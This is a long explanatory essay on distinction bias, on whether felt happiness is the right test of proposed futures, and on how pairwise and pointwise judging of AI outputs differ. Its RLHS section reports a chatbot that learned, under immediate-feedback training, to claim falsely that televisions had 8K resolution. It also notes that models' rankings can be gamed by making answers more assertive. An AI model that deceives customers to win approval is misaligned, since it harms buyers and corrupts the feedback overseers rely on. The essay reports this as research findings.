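The slope also doesn't show what a raise would do. Richer people differ from poorer ones in health, education and much else, and cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful. Both would tend to make the effect of money look larger than it is. But the app recorded how people felt at particular moments, so it could easily miss the relief of being able to pay an unexpected bill. Household income also covers everyone in the home, so adding $10,000 to a couple's joint income of $110,000 would go with a rise of only about 0.15 points.

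### When people go on comparing

All of these explanations assume that people mostly stop comparing once they have what they chose. That assumption is harder to make about money. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which people chose between a job that pays $45,000 while everyone else gets $40,000 and one that pays $50,000 while everyone else gets $55,000. A sizeable number took the lower salary, and those who took the higher one typically predicted that they would have been happier with the lower. People evidently expect to go on comparing salaries. Morewedge and colleagues suspect that people overestimate how often they will do so, and give up income for a pleasure they will seldom feel.

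Their reason is that comparison takes attention. A person has to keep both things in mind and find how they are alike before noticing how they differ.

In one of the five experiments with potato chips, people knew which food would follow the chips but hadn't yet tasted it. On a 143-millimetre line, those who only imagined eating rated the chips at 49 when chocolate was to follow and 102 when sardines were. Those who ate the chips rated them at 102 before chocolate and 114 before sardines. This 12-point difference could be chance, but with only 31 people in the whole experiment, the true difference could be as large as about 30 points. That would still be much smaller than the 53-point difference among those who only imagined eating. This suggests that comparison affects people less during the experience, though it may still have some effect.

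Some predictions were accurate or underestimated the difference. The overprediction disappeared at the slow pace of one chip every 45 seconds. People who only imagined eating rated the chips 26 points higher with sardines nearby than with chocolate, slightly less than the difference the eaters reported.

People who imagined eating the target chips after a gourmet brand or a generic one expected almost no difference (83 against 86), but people who actually ate them felt a contrast, even though the brands differed only in degree. This limits how far the theory of distinction bias can be applied, but doesn't refute it, because the eaters had tasted both kinds and so were still judging jointly. For example, a resident who visits her neighbour's slightly larger kitchen every week is in the same position as someone who has just eaten the gourmet chips.

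In the chocolate study, the effect of comparison may also have faded before the experience began. The students who chose for themselves had seen both options a few minutes earlier. Just before they started, Hsee and Zhang asked them to predict how they would feel overall, and their predictions were almost exactly right. Those who had picked the failure with the large chocolate predicted 0.24 and later reported 0.09, and those who had picked the success predicted 2.44 and reported 2.61. They hadn't yet started eating or writing, so neither activity can have driven the alternative from their minds. Perhaps making the choice was enough, since it left them only one option to think about.

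If that is right, the best time to ask people how they will feel may be just after they have provisionally chosen, while they can still change their minds. Hsee and Zhang didn't let anyone reconsider at that point, so the idea is untested. One drawback is that people who have just chosen may already be talking themselves into their choice.

The experiments on comparison during experience all lasted a few minutes. Living somewhere is more like eating one chip every 45 seconds, because there are long stretches when little occupies a person's attention. The students in the housing lottery had plenty of time and reminders to compare their houses with others, yet they were about as happy in the undesirable houses as in the desirable ones. This is the best available reason to think the results with food extend to homes. But those students were assigned their houses by chance, whereas a house hunter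 chooses hers and can remember a particular kitchen she turned down.

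## Whether felt happiness is the right test of a proposed future

The students in the housing lottery count as mistaken because they later felt much the same whichever house they got. In the strongest evidence for distinction bias, too, a gap between expected and reported feelings counts as an error. That test makes sense for a student who wants to enjoy where she lives. But a reviewer who picks a plan for a whole district may also care about differences that will never affect how most inhabitants feel.

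### Why feelings might be the right test

Hsee and Zhang distinguish two kinds of inconsistency. A person is internally inconsistent if her preference changes because of something that shouldn't matter, such as whether she sees one job candidate or two. She is substantively inconsistent if she fails to choose what is best for her. Hsee and Zhang class the older reversals as internal and their own results as substantive, the kind they consider more important. Their conclusion that the students who picked the large chocolate failed to choose what was best depends on an account of what is best, and they use overall happiness.

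In the chocolate study, the students choosing for others were told to use this standard, so those who picked the worse option failed at their own aim. Hsee and Zhang also think that happiness, broadly defined, is an ultimate goal for most people. A person who wants a higher salary usually wants it for the sake of something else, and if that doesn't make her life better, it's hard to say what she gained.

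People easily forget what a number is for. In another experiment by Hsee, Zhang and two colleagues, a short task earned 60 points and a long one earned 100. The points could only be exchanged for ice cream, with 60 buying vanilla and 100 buying the same amount of pistachio. Most people chose the long task, yet most preferred vanilla. A reviewer who picks a plan for its high score on some index may be making the same mistake, and asking how the inhabitants will feel is a good way to catch it.

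The happiness standard also does not favour trivial pleasures. Hsee and Zhang cite the economist Richard Easterlin, who observed that health and marriage affect happiness more than income or the size of a home. A reviewer who judged plans by happiness would therefore tend to choose a clinic over larger rooms.

### Why a difference nobody feels might still matter

Suppose two plans would leave the inhabitants equally happy, but under one of them the company that runs the district secretly reads everyone's letters and nobody ever finds out. Many people would say that the company still wrongs the inhabitants. If they are right, a plan can be worse without anyone feeling worse. Someone who thinks only feelings count can reply that we object because such secrets tend to come out in real life, and that the objection disappears if we imagine that this one never will, though readers will differ on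 whether it does.

A more practical objection is that only living people can report how happy they are, so surveys leave out those who have died. The living may also not feel a protection they haven't yet needed, such as the extra metre on a flood barrier.

Hsee and Zhang make an exception for college admissions officers, who want to find the students with the greatest academic potential. The exception applies only when the chooser wants something other than a good experience and comparing options side by side is a better way to find it. A small difference between two applicants' exam scores may matter to an admissions officer even if it would not affect how happy anyone feels.

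Hsee and Zhang present this as an exception to their advice, which suits their examples of houses, loudspeakers and jobs. Public decisions often concern deaths, risks and rights, so for someone reviewing plans, the exception may apply more often than the advice.

### Ten lives or twenty

Suppose one road plan for a district of 100,000 people would prevent 10 deaths a year and another would prevent 20. A reviewer who reads only one plan knows it saves lives but can't easily tell whether the number is large. She would probably give either plan about the same high rating. A reviewer who reads both immediately sees that one saves twice as many people.

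Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, found that people who rely on feeling respond to whether something is there but hardly to how much of it there is, while people who calculate respond more steadily to each addition. In the panda study, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Enough Is Enough* describes, participants said how much they would donate to save either one or four endangered pandas, shown as cute pictures or as dots. Those who saw dots offered significantly more for four pandas than for one, while those who saw pictures offered no more for four.

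The study varied how people thought about the pandas and measured what they said they would give. It did not test whether comparing helps. Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) question the wider theory that intuitive thinking explains why people respond weakly to amounts, so the evidence for the pattern may be stronger than the evidence for that explanation. Other evidence suggests that feeling can even weaken as numbers grow. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, 25 people in a brain scanner read headlines about one to tens of thousands of lives in danger. Their neural responses to money at risk rose with the amount, but their responses to lives at risk in their own country fell as the number rose. With so few people, this is only suggestive.

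People who judge one programme alone may also go by a figure that is easier to evaluate than the number of lives saved, such as the share of people at risk who are saved. *Pseudoinefficacy* cites a study in which participants preferred a programme that saved two lives a year out of 4 people at risk to one that saved two out of 1,700. Half is obviously a large share, but few people know how many lives a programme ought to save.

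Comparison can help people notice who needs more. In an experiment with 287 participants, *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* tested donations to two charities, one much closer to its fundraising goal than the other. People who saw only one charity gave about 56 on average if it was far from its goal and 51 if it was close, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw both gave an average of 65 to the charity farther from its goal and 35 to the other. These averages add up to 100, so this group was apparently dividing a fixed sum, which would widen the gap because giving more to one charity meant giving less to the other.

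Seeing two amounts together doesn't guarantee that people will respond to the difference. Li, Liu and Li (2019), in *Frozen by stress*, asked each of 248 people what they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten. Less stressed people offered $48.47 for five and $59.11 for ten, while more stressed people offered $55.66 and $57.86, a difference that was not reliable. The study found only a correlation with stress.

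Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, describes two views of the value of saving lives. On one, every life has equal value, so saving *N* lives is worth *N* times as much as saving one. On the other, large losses are disproportionately serious because they can threaten the survival of a community. On either view, saving 20 lives is worth much more than saving 10. Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would risk his life for one suffering man but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million".

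Someone who thinks that only wellbeing matters can agree with all of this. She can add up the wellbeing of everyone a plan affects, including the people it keeps alive. Suppose each person saved lives another 40 years, at 5 points a year above the level at which life is no better than not living. The 10 extra lives saved each year are then worth

10 × 40 × 5 = 2,000 points.

Suppose the plan that saves fewer lives has prettier streets, which make each of the 100,000 inhabitants 0.01 points happier every year. That is worth

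100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 points a year.

The safer roads win by two to one, although the typical inhabitant would hardly notice either advantage.

A survey of the inhabitants would support the opposite choice. If each extra death made 20 friends and relatives 2 points less happy for a year, average happiness would fall by only 10 × 20 × 2 / 100,000 = 0.004 points, less than the 0.01 points that the streets add. This comparison mistakenly leaves out the people who died. A reviewer can include them and still keep wellbeing as her aim.

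### A 1 percent or a 2 percent chance of catastrophe

Suppose the two plans put a chemical factory in different places. Over 50 years, the first plan carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people, and the second a 2 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is 50 under the first and 100 under the second.

The inhabitants will almost certainly live through those 50 years without an accident under either plan, so how they feel won't show which plan was safer. A researcher would need to follow about 2,300 districts under each plan to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. A reviewer has only one district and can't wait for the results of such a study.

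She would also struggle to judge either probability alone. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical facility and compared this risk with others, such as dying in a car accident, to see whether people could tell which plants were safer. They conclude that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, which they explain by evaluability.

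Showing 1 percent beside 2 percent therefore helps the reviewer see that one risk is double the other, but she may still not know whether 1 percent is alarming. Ten road deaths a year for 50 years is 500 deaths, ten times the 50 expected deaths that separate the two sites. The choice of road plan therefore matters more if she counts only expected deaths, but it may not if she agrees that losing 5,000 people at once would do further damage to the community.

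Relying on feeling also distorts how people respond to probabilities. Reducing the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent prevents 50 expected deaths, and so does reducing it from 1 percent to zero. Someone who responds mainly to whether a danger exists will value the second reduction far more. Hsee and Rottenstreich suggest that feeling may partly explain why people weigh probabilities unevenly.

A defender of felt happiness could object that risk does affect how people feel, because they worry about it. Sunstein, writing about terrorism and air travel, argues that an assessment of such dangers would be "ludicrously incomplete" if it ignored emotional reactions, which are harms in themselves. When he flew about a week after the attacks he discusses, he believed the danger was very low but was still miserable the night before.

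The reviewer should count such fear, but she can't use it to judge which site is safer, because people may be as frightened by a 1 percent risk as by a 2 percent one. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, call this insensitivity probability neglect and warn that it leads people to overreact, for example by driving when flying would be safer. A better reply is to count expected wellbeing, including the years people would lose in an accident. On that measure the 1 percent site is better even if nobody worries about either.

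### A right that 50 people use

Suppose one plan lets tenants appeal against eviction to an independent tribunal, and the other doesn't. About 50 of the 100,000 inhabitants would appeal each year.

Having a right or lacking it is a difference in kind, like Hsee and Zhang's example of whether a job includes health insurance. A reviewer who reads only the plan with the tribunal can therefore see that the tribunal is good, but one who reads only the other plan may not notice that it lacks a tribunal. Comparing the plans would show her.

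Adding up happiness gives a very different result here than it did for the roads. If each appeal leaves a tenant 2 points happier for a year, the right adds 50 × 2 = 100 points a year, while the prettier streets add 1,000. Someone who counts only felt happiness should choose the streets, unless the right has other benefits.

The right to appeal an eviction may well benefit people who never use it. Landlords might evict fewer people unfairly if they expected an appeal, and tenants who never appealed might feel more secure. If that security made everyone 0.01 points happier, it would match the value of the streets. But a survey could hardly confirm this. If people's ratings typically vary by about 2 points, detecting a 0.01-point difference would take more than 600,000 people under each plan, several times the district's population.

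Without those benefits, someone who defends felt happiness as the test has to accept that the district loses little by dropping the right. An opponent will say that a tenant whose landlord evicts her unjustly still has a legitimate complaint, however much other people enjoy the streets. Experiments on evaluation can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can agree about how everyone feels.

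Comparison can make the numbers in such a conflict clear without showing how much they should count. In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, Wiss, Andersson and colleagues (2015) had people consider a potentially life-saving vaccine that would go to one child unless they intervened to give it to five others. Seeing that five is more than one doesn't settle the moral question of whether the one child has a claim to the vaccine that outweighs the difference.

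Slovic argues that we can't rely on moral feelings alone to respond to genocide, since they don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, and that we also need moral argument and law. A right to appeal similarly protects the next tenant whether or not anyone feels strongly about her case.

### What the chooser is trying to find out

A reviewer comparing plans may be asking how life under each will feel, how many people each will save or harm, or whether each is just. Her question determines whether she is wrong to give weight to a difference that the people living under the plans won't notice.

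If someone compares proposed futures to learn how life in them will feel, she makes a mistake in expecting a difference that the inhabitants won't feel, such as a lasting gain in happiness from slightly larger kitchens.

If she is asking how many people a plan affects, the right test is the number of people. She is right to think that saving 20 lives is worth twice as much as saving 10, even if the inhabitants would report being equally happy. She can still exaggerate the difference, for instance by treating 20 lives as five times as valuable as 10 because the contrast is so striking, but how people feel wouldn't reveal that mistake.

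Whether side-by-side comparison can exaggerate differences in justice depends on what justice is. Hsee and Zhang recount an argument by Kahneman and two colleagues that theorists of fairness compare scenarios side by side, which consumers rarely do, and so give too much weight to features that stand out in comparison but hardly influence what consumers find fair. The theorists are mistaken if a fair plan is one that the people living under it would find fair. But if a plan can be unjust even when nobody living under it objects, the theorists may have noticed an injustice that the consumers missed.

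A single feature can also raise more than one of these questions. Suppose one plan puts the clinic ten minutes closer to most homes. People would probably be no happier on an ordinary day, so a reviewer who expects them to be is likely to be wrong. But the ten minutes could save the life of someone having a heart attack, and giving weight to the distance for that reason is not an exaggeration.

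## What experiments on comparing AI outputs show

Developers of AI systems also have to choose between judging options together and judging them one at a time when they evaluate a model's answers. In pairwise comparison, a form of joint evaluation, a judge picks the better of two answers. In pointwise scoring, a form of separate evaluation, a judge scores one answer by itself. In some experiments on these methods, the researchers knew which answer was better, so they could see which method gave the wrong result. In others, people went on to use what they had judged.

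### How choices become scores

Typically, a person reads a request and two answers to it, and picks the better one. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* explains that developers ask for choices because people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Often an AI judge, a language model instructed to assess other models' answers, makes the choice instead. Developers use the choices to rank models or to train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that people chose. Developers then adjust the first model to produce answers that score highly.

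A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the choices into scores. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the probability that a judge picks A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

When the scores are equal, judges pick A half the time. If A leads by 1, they pick it 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by 3, 95 percent. Conversely, if a share *p* of judges picks A, the gap between the scores is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

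The gap therefore reflects how consistently judges pick one option, which can differ from how much better that option is. If two houses are identical except that one has a slightly larger kitchen, and 99 of 100 people choose it, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. If 60 of 100 people choose a house near their work over one with a garden, the gap is only about 0.4, even though some of them would be much happier in one house than in the other. The formula works well if judges are less consistent when a difference matters less. It exaggerates differences that are obvious but trivial, as the difference in kitchens may be.

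Developers lose more information when they record choices. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, which Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models. On the eight-point scale, a rater who sees no difference must still pick a side. Most developers then keep only which answer won, so a slight preference and a strong one are recorded identically.

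This does little harm if people who see no difference choose at random, because their choices cancel out over many pairs and the scores stay close. But if a minor feature, such as a confident tone, leads most of them to choose the output that has it, the formula will count it as a real advantage.

### When irrelevant features decide a comparison

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether minor features sway AI judges in this way. They used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots. Each AI judge first compared two answers. Another model rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier and more complex, or more flattering. It was instructed to keep the factual content the same, including any mistakes. The judge then compared the two answers again.

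On average, the rewriting reversed the verdict in about 35 percent of cases when the judge compared answers, and in only 9 percent when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. All three kinds of rewriting had about the same effect. The judges ranged from 3 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and their size made little difference.

A reversal isn't necessarily a mistake, since a more assertive answer to an open question might be better. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a right answer. They asked for replies that followed three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked compliance with a program. They told the judges to consider only the formatting. When two replies both followed every rule, judges who scored them separately gave identical scores in 85 to 93 percent of cases. Judges who compared them declared a tie in only 2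 to 7 percent of cases, although the instructions allowed ties, and they tended to favour the reply with the added feature.

Tripathi and colleagues then tested pairs of replies in which one followed all the rules and the other broke some. Comparing the replies and scoring them separately both usually identified the better one. When the researchers made the worse reply more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that reply broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. A developer could exploit this by making a model's answers more assertive. When the researchers did this to the answers of the three lowest-ranked models, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, but much less in one based on separate scores.

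This resembles distinction bias in that a feature gains weight when another option lacks it. But the judges were asked to assess formatting, not to predict how a reader would feel. The results therefore show that comparison can give weight to irrelevant contrasts, but not that it makes anyone mispredict an experience. All four judges were openly available models from 2024. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's models, partly because these strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

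Separate scores may also have changed less because they are coarse. A judge that gives nearly every answer a 6 will rarely change its score because of a confident tone, but it will also rarely score a better answer higher. The formatting test partly addresses this concern, since separate scores still identified the compliant reply. But many faults are harder to notice in a reply seen alone than a missing paragraph is.

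### What separate scores miss

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, tested judges on subtler faults. They wrote 403 conversations in which an assistant learns about a user, each with two replies to the user's last request. In one conversation, the user first insists on a fully online degree course, but later says that some classes on campus would suit her because her working hours have become regular. One reply accounts for the change, and the other follows her old requirement. The replies are otherwise as alike as Liu and colleagues could make them.

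Five AI judges, most of them much newer than those in the formatting test, read the whole conversation. In one test, they compared the two replies and said which made better use of what the user had said. In the other, they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. The results follow, with the wrong verdicts calculated by subtraction.

| | Right reply ahead | Tie | Wrong reply ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
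| Comparing the two replies | 89.0% | none counted | 11.0% |
| Scoring each reply separately | 63.0% | 35.9% | 1.1% |

When judges scored the replies separately, they gave tied scores to more than a third of the pairs but almost never scored the wrong reply higher. When they compared the replies side by side, they picked the right one more often, but they also picked the wrong one ten times as often. With ties settled by coin toss, separate scoring would be right about 81 percent of the time, so comparison helped the judges tell the replies apart.

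Liu and colleagues still don't recommend comparison as the solution. They want to know whether a judge can spot a fault under the same conditions as an assistant's user, who receives one reply with no better version beside it. Two human annotators read replies one at a time and caught 94.4 percent of those that neglected something relevant about the user, while the best AI judge with published results caught 63.9 percent. On replies that used information they should have ignored, the annotators did worse than that judge, catching 56 percent against its 70 percent. These figures are rough, since there were only two annotators and about 40 replies of each kind, but they suggest that a judge who understands the situation can see some faults without a comparison.

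Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found another weakness in separate scores. One AI judge may favour terse systems and another chatty ones, so a ranking depends partly on who is judging. Asking more questions averages out the luck of which questions came up, but the judge's tastes remain. Anand measures how reliably a test distinguishes between systems on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single judge, even an unlimited number of questions can't raise reliability above

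σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²),

where σ_s² is how much the systems really vary in their scores, and σ_sj² is how much the scores vary because particular judges favour particular systems.

On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.600 across nine judges and 0.798 across the six that were current models. For those six, it ranged from 0.829 to 0.929 on three other sets of questions.

Comparing answers almost removed the ceiling. Anand had four judges compare each of 12 systems with the same opponent on 24 questions, varying whether the system's answer came first or second. The judges hardly disagreed about which answer was better, so the ceiling was 0.986. The experiment was small, but even the lower end of its margin of error, 0.934, is above every ceiling for separate scores.

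A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, and for one system the difference was 25 points. In 53 published comparisons of win rates, the median improvement was 7.0 points. A developer who always put the new model's answer first could therefore mistake the effect of order for an improvement in the model. Showing each pair in both orders mostly solves the problem, but only about 16 percent of the relevant papers that Anand checked report controlling for order.

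Anand's results and those of Tripathi and colleagues measure different things, although they seem to favour opposite methods. Reliability is high whenever judges agree, even if they agree because they all lean toward the assertive answer. Comparison can therefore produce verdicts that are very consistent but wrong. Tests with a known right answer are needed to show whether consistent verdicts are also correct.

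Separate scores also improved when judges had more guidance. Anand rescored the MT-Bench questions with the benchmark's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for the maths, reasoning and coding questions. On matched material, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 on 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. Giving judges this guidance is much like telling students the usual range of distortion in CD players. Because Anand changed several things at once, it isn't clear whether the reference answers or the wider scale made the difference.

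### Close calls

If two options are nearly the same, people may choose differently each time. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) asked people to compare summaries of 100 news articles by two language models. Each model wrote several summaries of an article, and people saw five different pairs. They picked the same model only 46 percent of the time, although they could say they had no preference.

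Ghosh and colleagues suggest checking beforehand whether a comparison is worth making. They measure how similar each model's answers are to one another, take the higher figure, and subtract the similarity between the two models' answers. A high result means at least one model has a recognisable style of its own, and people's choices were more consistent in those cases. The measure can show that a comparison is likely to be noisy, but not whether a consistent choice matters.

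Asking how strong a preference is might help with that. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show people two pairs of recordings, for example of a simulated machine attempting the same task in different ways. People first say which pair is easier to tell apart and then judge only that pair. The first answer indicates which difference is larger, without anyone having to put a number on it. Feng and colleagues report promising results on standard control tasks, where learning a good strategy requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another.

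This would improve on recording only the winner, but it wouldn't remove distinction bias, because people would still be reporting how large a difference looks when they compare. A house hunter may find two kitchens of different sizes easier to tell apart than two neighbourhoods she has visited once each. Her answers would then indicate a larger difference between the kitchens, even if the neighbourhood will affect her far more.

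Such preferences may also be very weak. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. After some pairs, the next page showed only the answer they had chosen and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, Wu secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice. People objected in only 9 percent of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

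This doesn't mean that 91 percent of recorded preferences are wrong, since developers don't normally swap people's choices. Some people may also have noticed the swaps without objecting, as 40 percent showed some awareness of them, in some cases only in a questionnaire afterwards. The original preferences were probably weak, though. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The results also fit Hsee and Zhang's view that a comparison has less influence once one option is out of sight, though people may have forgotten which answer they read.

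AI judges were firmer in some ways. When Wu calmly told 15 of them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, nine accepted the claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. But the judges could still see their earlier replies, and when those replies gave only a choice without reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. When the user openly argued for the other answer, a typical judge gave in about 91 percent of the time.

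Weak preferences matter because reward models learn a lot from them. For each pair, training reduces

−ln P(chosen answer),

where P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. How hard training pushes the two scores apart is proportional to 1 − P. When the reward model gives both answers the same score, the push is 0.5. When the chosen answer already leads by 3, the push is only about 0.05. A close call can therefore move the scores about ten times as much as a clear win.

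In one experiment, Wu reversed the recorded choice in 30 percent of the pairs before training two reward models. When these were the pairs with the largest gaps in score, both models still learned most of what they had learned from the original choices. When they were the pairs with the smallest gaps, the models learned almost nothing useful. Reversing choices at random did less visible damage. At a 10 percent reversal rate, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice.

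### Choosing a plan and then using it

None of these experiments tested whether an answer was useful to the person who preferred it. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, with 126 people and 300 questions. Some were math word problems, and others were trivia questions that required several facts, such as where the first tsar was born. For each question, AI models had written two step-by-step plans for finding the answer. A plan for the tsar question might begin with finding out who the first tsar was.

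People read both plans and voted for the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then got one of the two at random, regardless of their vote, and followed it step by step with a calculator or a search engine. Like the chocolate study, this design separates choosing an option from using it.

Some people are better than others at trivia, so Balepur and colleagues had to separate the quality of a plan from the skill of the person using it. In their model, the probability that a person answers correctly is

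P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*θ* − *β*))),

where *θ* is the person's skill, *β* is how difficult the question is with that plan, and *γ* is how sharply success depends on skill. This is the Bradley–Terry curve, with a person competing against a question. They modelled the time people took to answer correctly in a similar way. For any question, the plan with the lower difficulty was the more helpful one.

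People's votes, the preferences of AI judges, and the success of an AI agent that followed the same plans were all poor predictors of which plan helped more. None was right more than 63 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a coin toss. People tended to vote for plans that were short or that resembled the question, but neither feature made a plan more helpful. People also did about as well with plans they had voted against as with plans they had voted for.

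The 63 percent may understate how well people can judge, because the study's measure of helpfulness is uncertain. The 4,388 attempts average about seven for each of the 600 plans, which is few for deciding which of two similar plans is better. Even a perfect judge would therefore sometimes disagree with the measure. The last finding is harder to dismiss because it compares how people did with plans they preferred and with plans they didn't, which doesn't require identifying the better plan for each question.

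This looks a lot like distinction bias, since people saw a difference between two plans when they compared them, and the difference mostly disappeared in use. But Balepur and colleagues recorded which plan people preferred, not how much better they expected to do with it, so the study can't show that people exaggerated the difference. Unlike Hsee and Zhang in the word list study, they also had no group that judged one option alone, and people reading a single plan might have been just as impressed by its brevity. The study also measured speed and accuracy, which can improve without people enjoying the task more.

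An obvious remedy is to ask people for feedback after they have seen the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* on chatbots that advise customers. In one setting, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three products, but the customer can't. They scored each outcome as follows.

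| What the customer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product that lacks the feature | −1 |
| Buys a product that has the feature | Lowest price of a suitable product ÷ price paid |

For example, a customer who pays $600 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $450 scores 0.75.

Some chatbots were trained on feedback given straight after the conversation, as is usual. Customers' satisfaction rose steadily during training, but their actual results got worse. The average score eventually fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot had learned to claim falsely that two televisions had 8K resolution. When the feedback came after a simulation of the purchase and its outcome, satisfaction and results improved together, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

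Liang and colleagues' explanation is that immediate feedback depends on what the customer expects to happen, which a chatbot can influence by what it says. Training on this feedback then rewards chatbots for raising false hopes. A simulation can also be wrong, but if it runs without access to the conversation, the chatbot can't benefit from distorting it.

A language model played the customer in most of these experiments, although an online study with human participants also found better results and higher satisfaction with chatbots trained on later feedback. The experiments don't test distinction bias directly, because the simulated customers compared two conversations in both conditions and only the timing of the feedback changed. Later feedback also corrected a false belief about the product, whereas someone with distinction bias may know every specification and still misjudge how much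 each will matter.

Simulated outcomes may be less useful against distinction bias. A simulation can easily show that a television lacks 8K resolution, but to correct the bias it would also have to predict whether the owner will notice the difference in sharpness after a month with no other screen beside it. A language model trained on people's comparisons could make the same mistake as those people.

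## How the bias would affect people choosing between AI-proposed plans

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who choose between an AI system's plans overestimate how much the differences will matter to those who live with the result. Balepur and colleagues came close with their trivia plans, but they didn't measure how large a difference people expected. Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming in or panning out* describes a related pilot in which Cyrille Grumbach of ETH Zürich and Jacqueline Ng Lane compare showing evaluators AI recommendations about a solution's novelty and feasibility at once with showing them one after the other. The pilot varies how the criteria appear, whereas a test of distinction bias would vary whether people see the plans alone or together.

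Any answer about how the bias would affect people choosing between AI-proposed plans is inferred from experiments on poems, word lists, chocolates and job candidates, so it is less certain than their findings.

### Two plans with the poem book's numbers

Suppose an AI system proposes two cultural programmes for a district whose inhabitants like both music and film. Plan A provides 240 concerts a year and no film screenings. Plan B provides 80 of each. Suppose also that people rate numbers of concerts and screenings exactly as the students in the poem book study rated numbers of copies sold. Reviewers, who compare the plans, rate them like the students who saw every scenario, while inhabitants, who know only their own plan, rate it like the students who saw one.

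| | Plan A (240 concerts, 0 screenings) | Plan B (80 concerts, 80 screenings) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who compare the plans | 8.54 + 1.66 = 10.20 | 3.34 + 3.34 = 6.68 |
| Inhabitants who know one plan | 7.86 + 2.18 = 10.04 | 7.14 + 7.14 = 14.28 |

The reviewers prefer plan A by 3.52 points, but the inhabitants would be happier with plan B by 4.24 points. Both groups give plan A almost the same total, so the reversal comes from plan B. Its 80 concerts seem few to reviewers who compare them with 240, but plenty to inhabitants who have never heard of the larger number.

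Adding the ratings is an assumption, since nobody in the poem book study rated two things at once. Averaging them would give the same order, because each plan has two attributes. Unequal weights could change it. If concerts matter *w* times as much as screenings, reviewers prefer plan A when

5.20*w* > 1.68, or *w* > 0.32,

and inhabitants are happier with plan A only when

0.72*w* > 4.96, or *w* > 6.9.

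The reversal therefore holds if concerts matter between a third as much and almost seven times as much as screenings. But it disappears if people judge a programme by its worst part. Reviewers would then choose plan B too, since its worst rating is 3.34 and plan A's is 1.66.

The example also borrows the students' ratings, but the students who compared values saw four of them, while these reviewers see only 0, 80 and 240. The students who saw one value were imagining a success, whereas the inhabitants have to live with a programme for years. So the totals illustrate how a reversal could arise, but not how often to expect one.

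### Plans that have already passed a filter

Plans as lopsided as A may never reach the reviewers. In Drexler's open agency, for instance, critics look for problems in the proposals before people choose. Suppose the critics reject every plan that falls below the inhabitants' reference point on any attribute they check. The surviving plans are all good on those attributes and differ only in how good they are. Hsee and Zhang expect comparison to exaggerate this kind of difference. So the better the filter, the more the final choice will depend on differences that the inhabitants hardly feel.

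The filter also limits the harm from the bias. In the chocolate study, the choosers went wrong because one of the options contained something unpleasant. If every remaining plan is good in every respect, a reviewer who exaggerates an advantage still picks a plan that people will like. The bias does harm when the plan she picks is worse in some way that the critics didn't check. For example, two housing plans may look equally sound when finished, but the one with slightly larger flats takes ten years to build and the other takes four. If the critics examined only the finished district, they wouldn't have ruled out the slower plan for its decade of building noise.

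A study of AI-written research plans has much of this structure. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write better plans for machine learning research. They asked 25 experts to compare its plans with those of the original model on 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes per goal. The main question was how useful each plan would be if an average graduate student carried it out, so the experts were predicting on behalf of someone who would normally have only one plan.

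The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of their judgments, yet the average scores were close, at 7.89 and 7.31 out of 10. A score of 8 meant a clear plan that a student could mostly follow, with only minor mistakes. The experts thought the trained model's plans were sounder and more likely to produce good results, but they found them more feasible in only 36 percent of judgments and clearer to execute in 44 percent.

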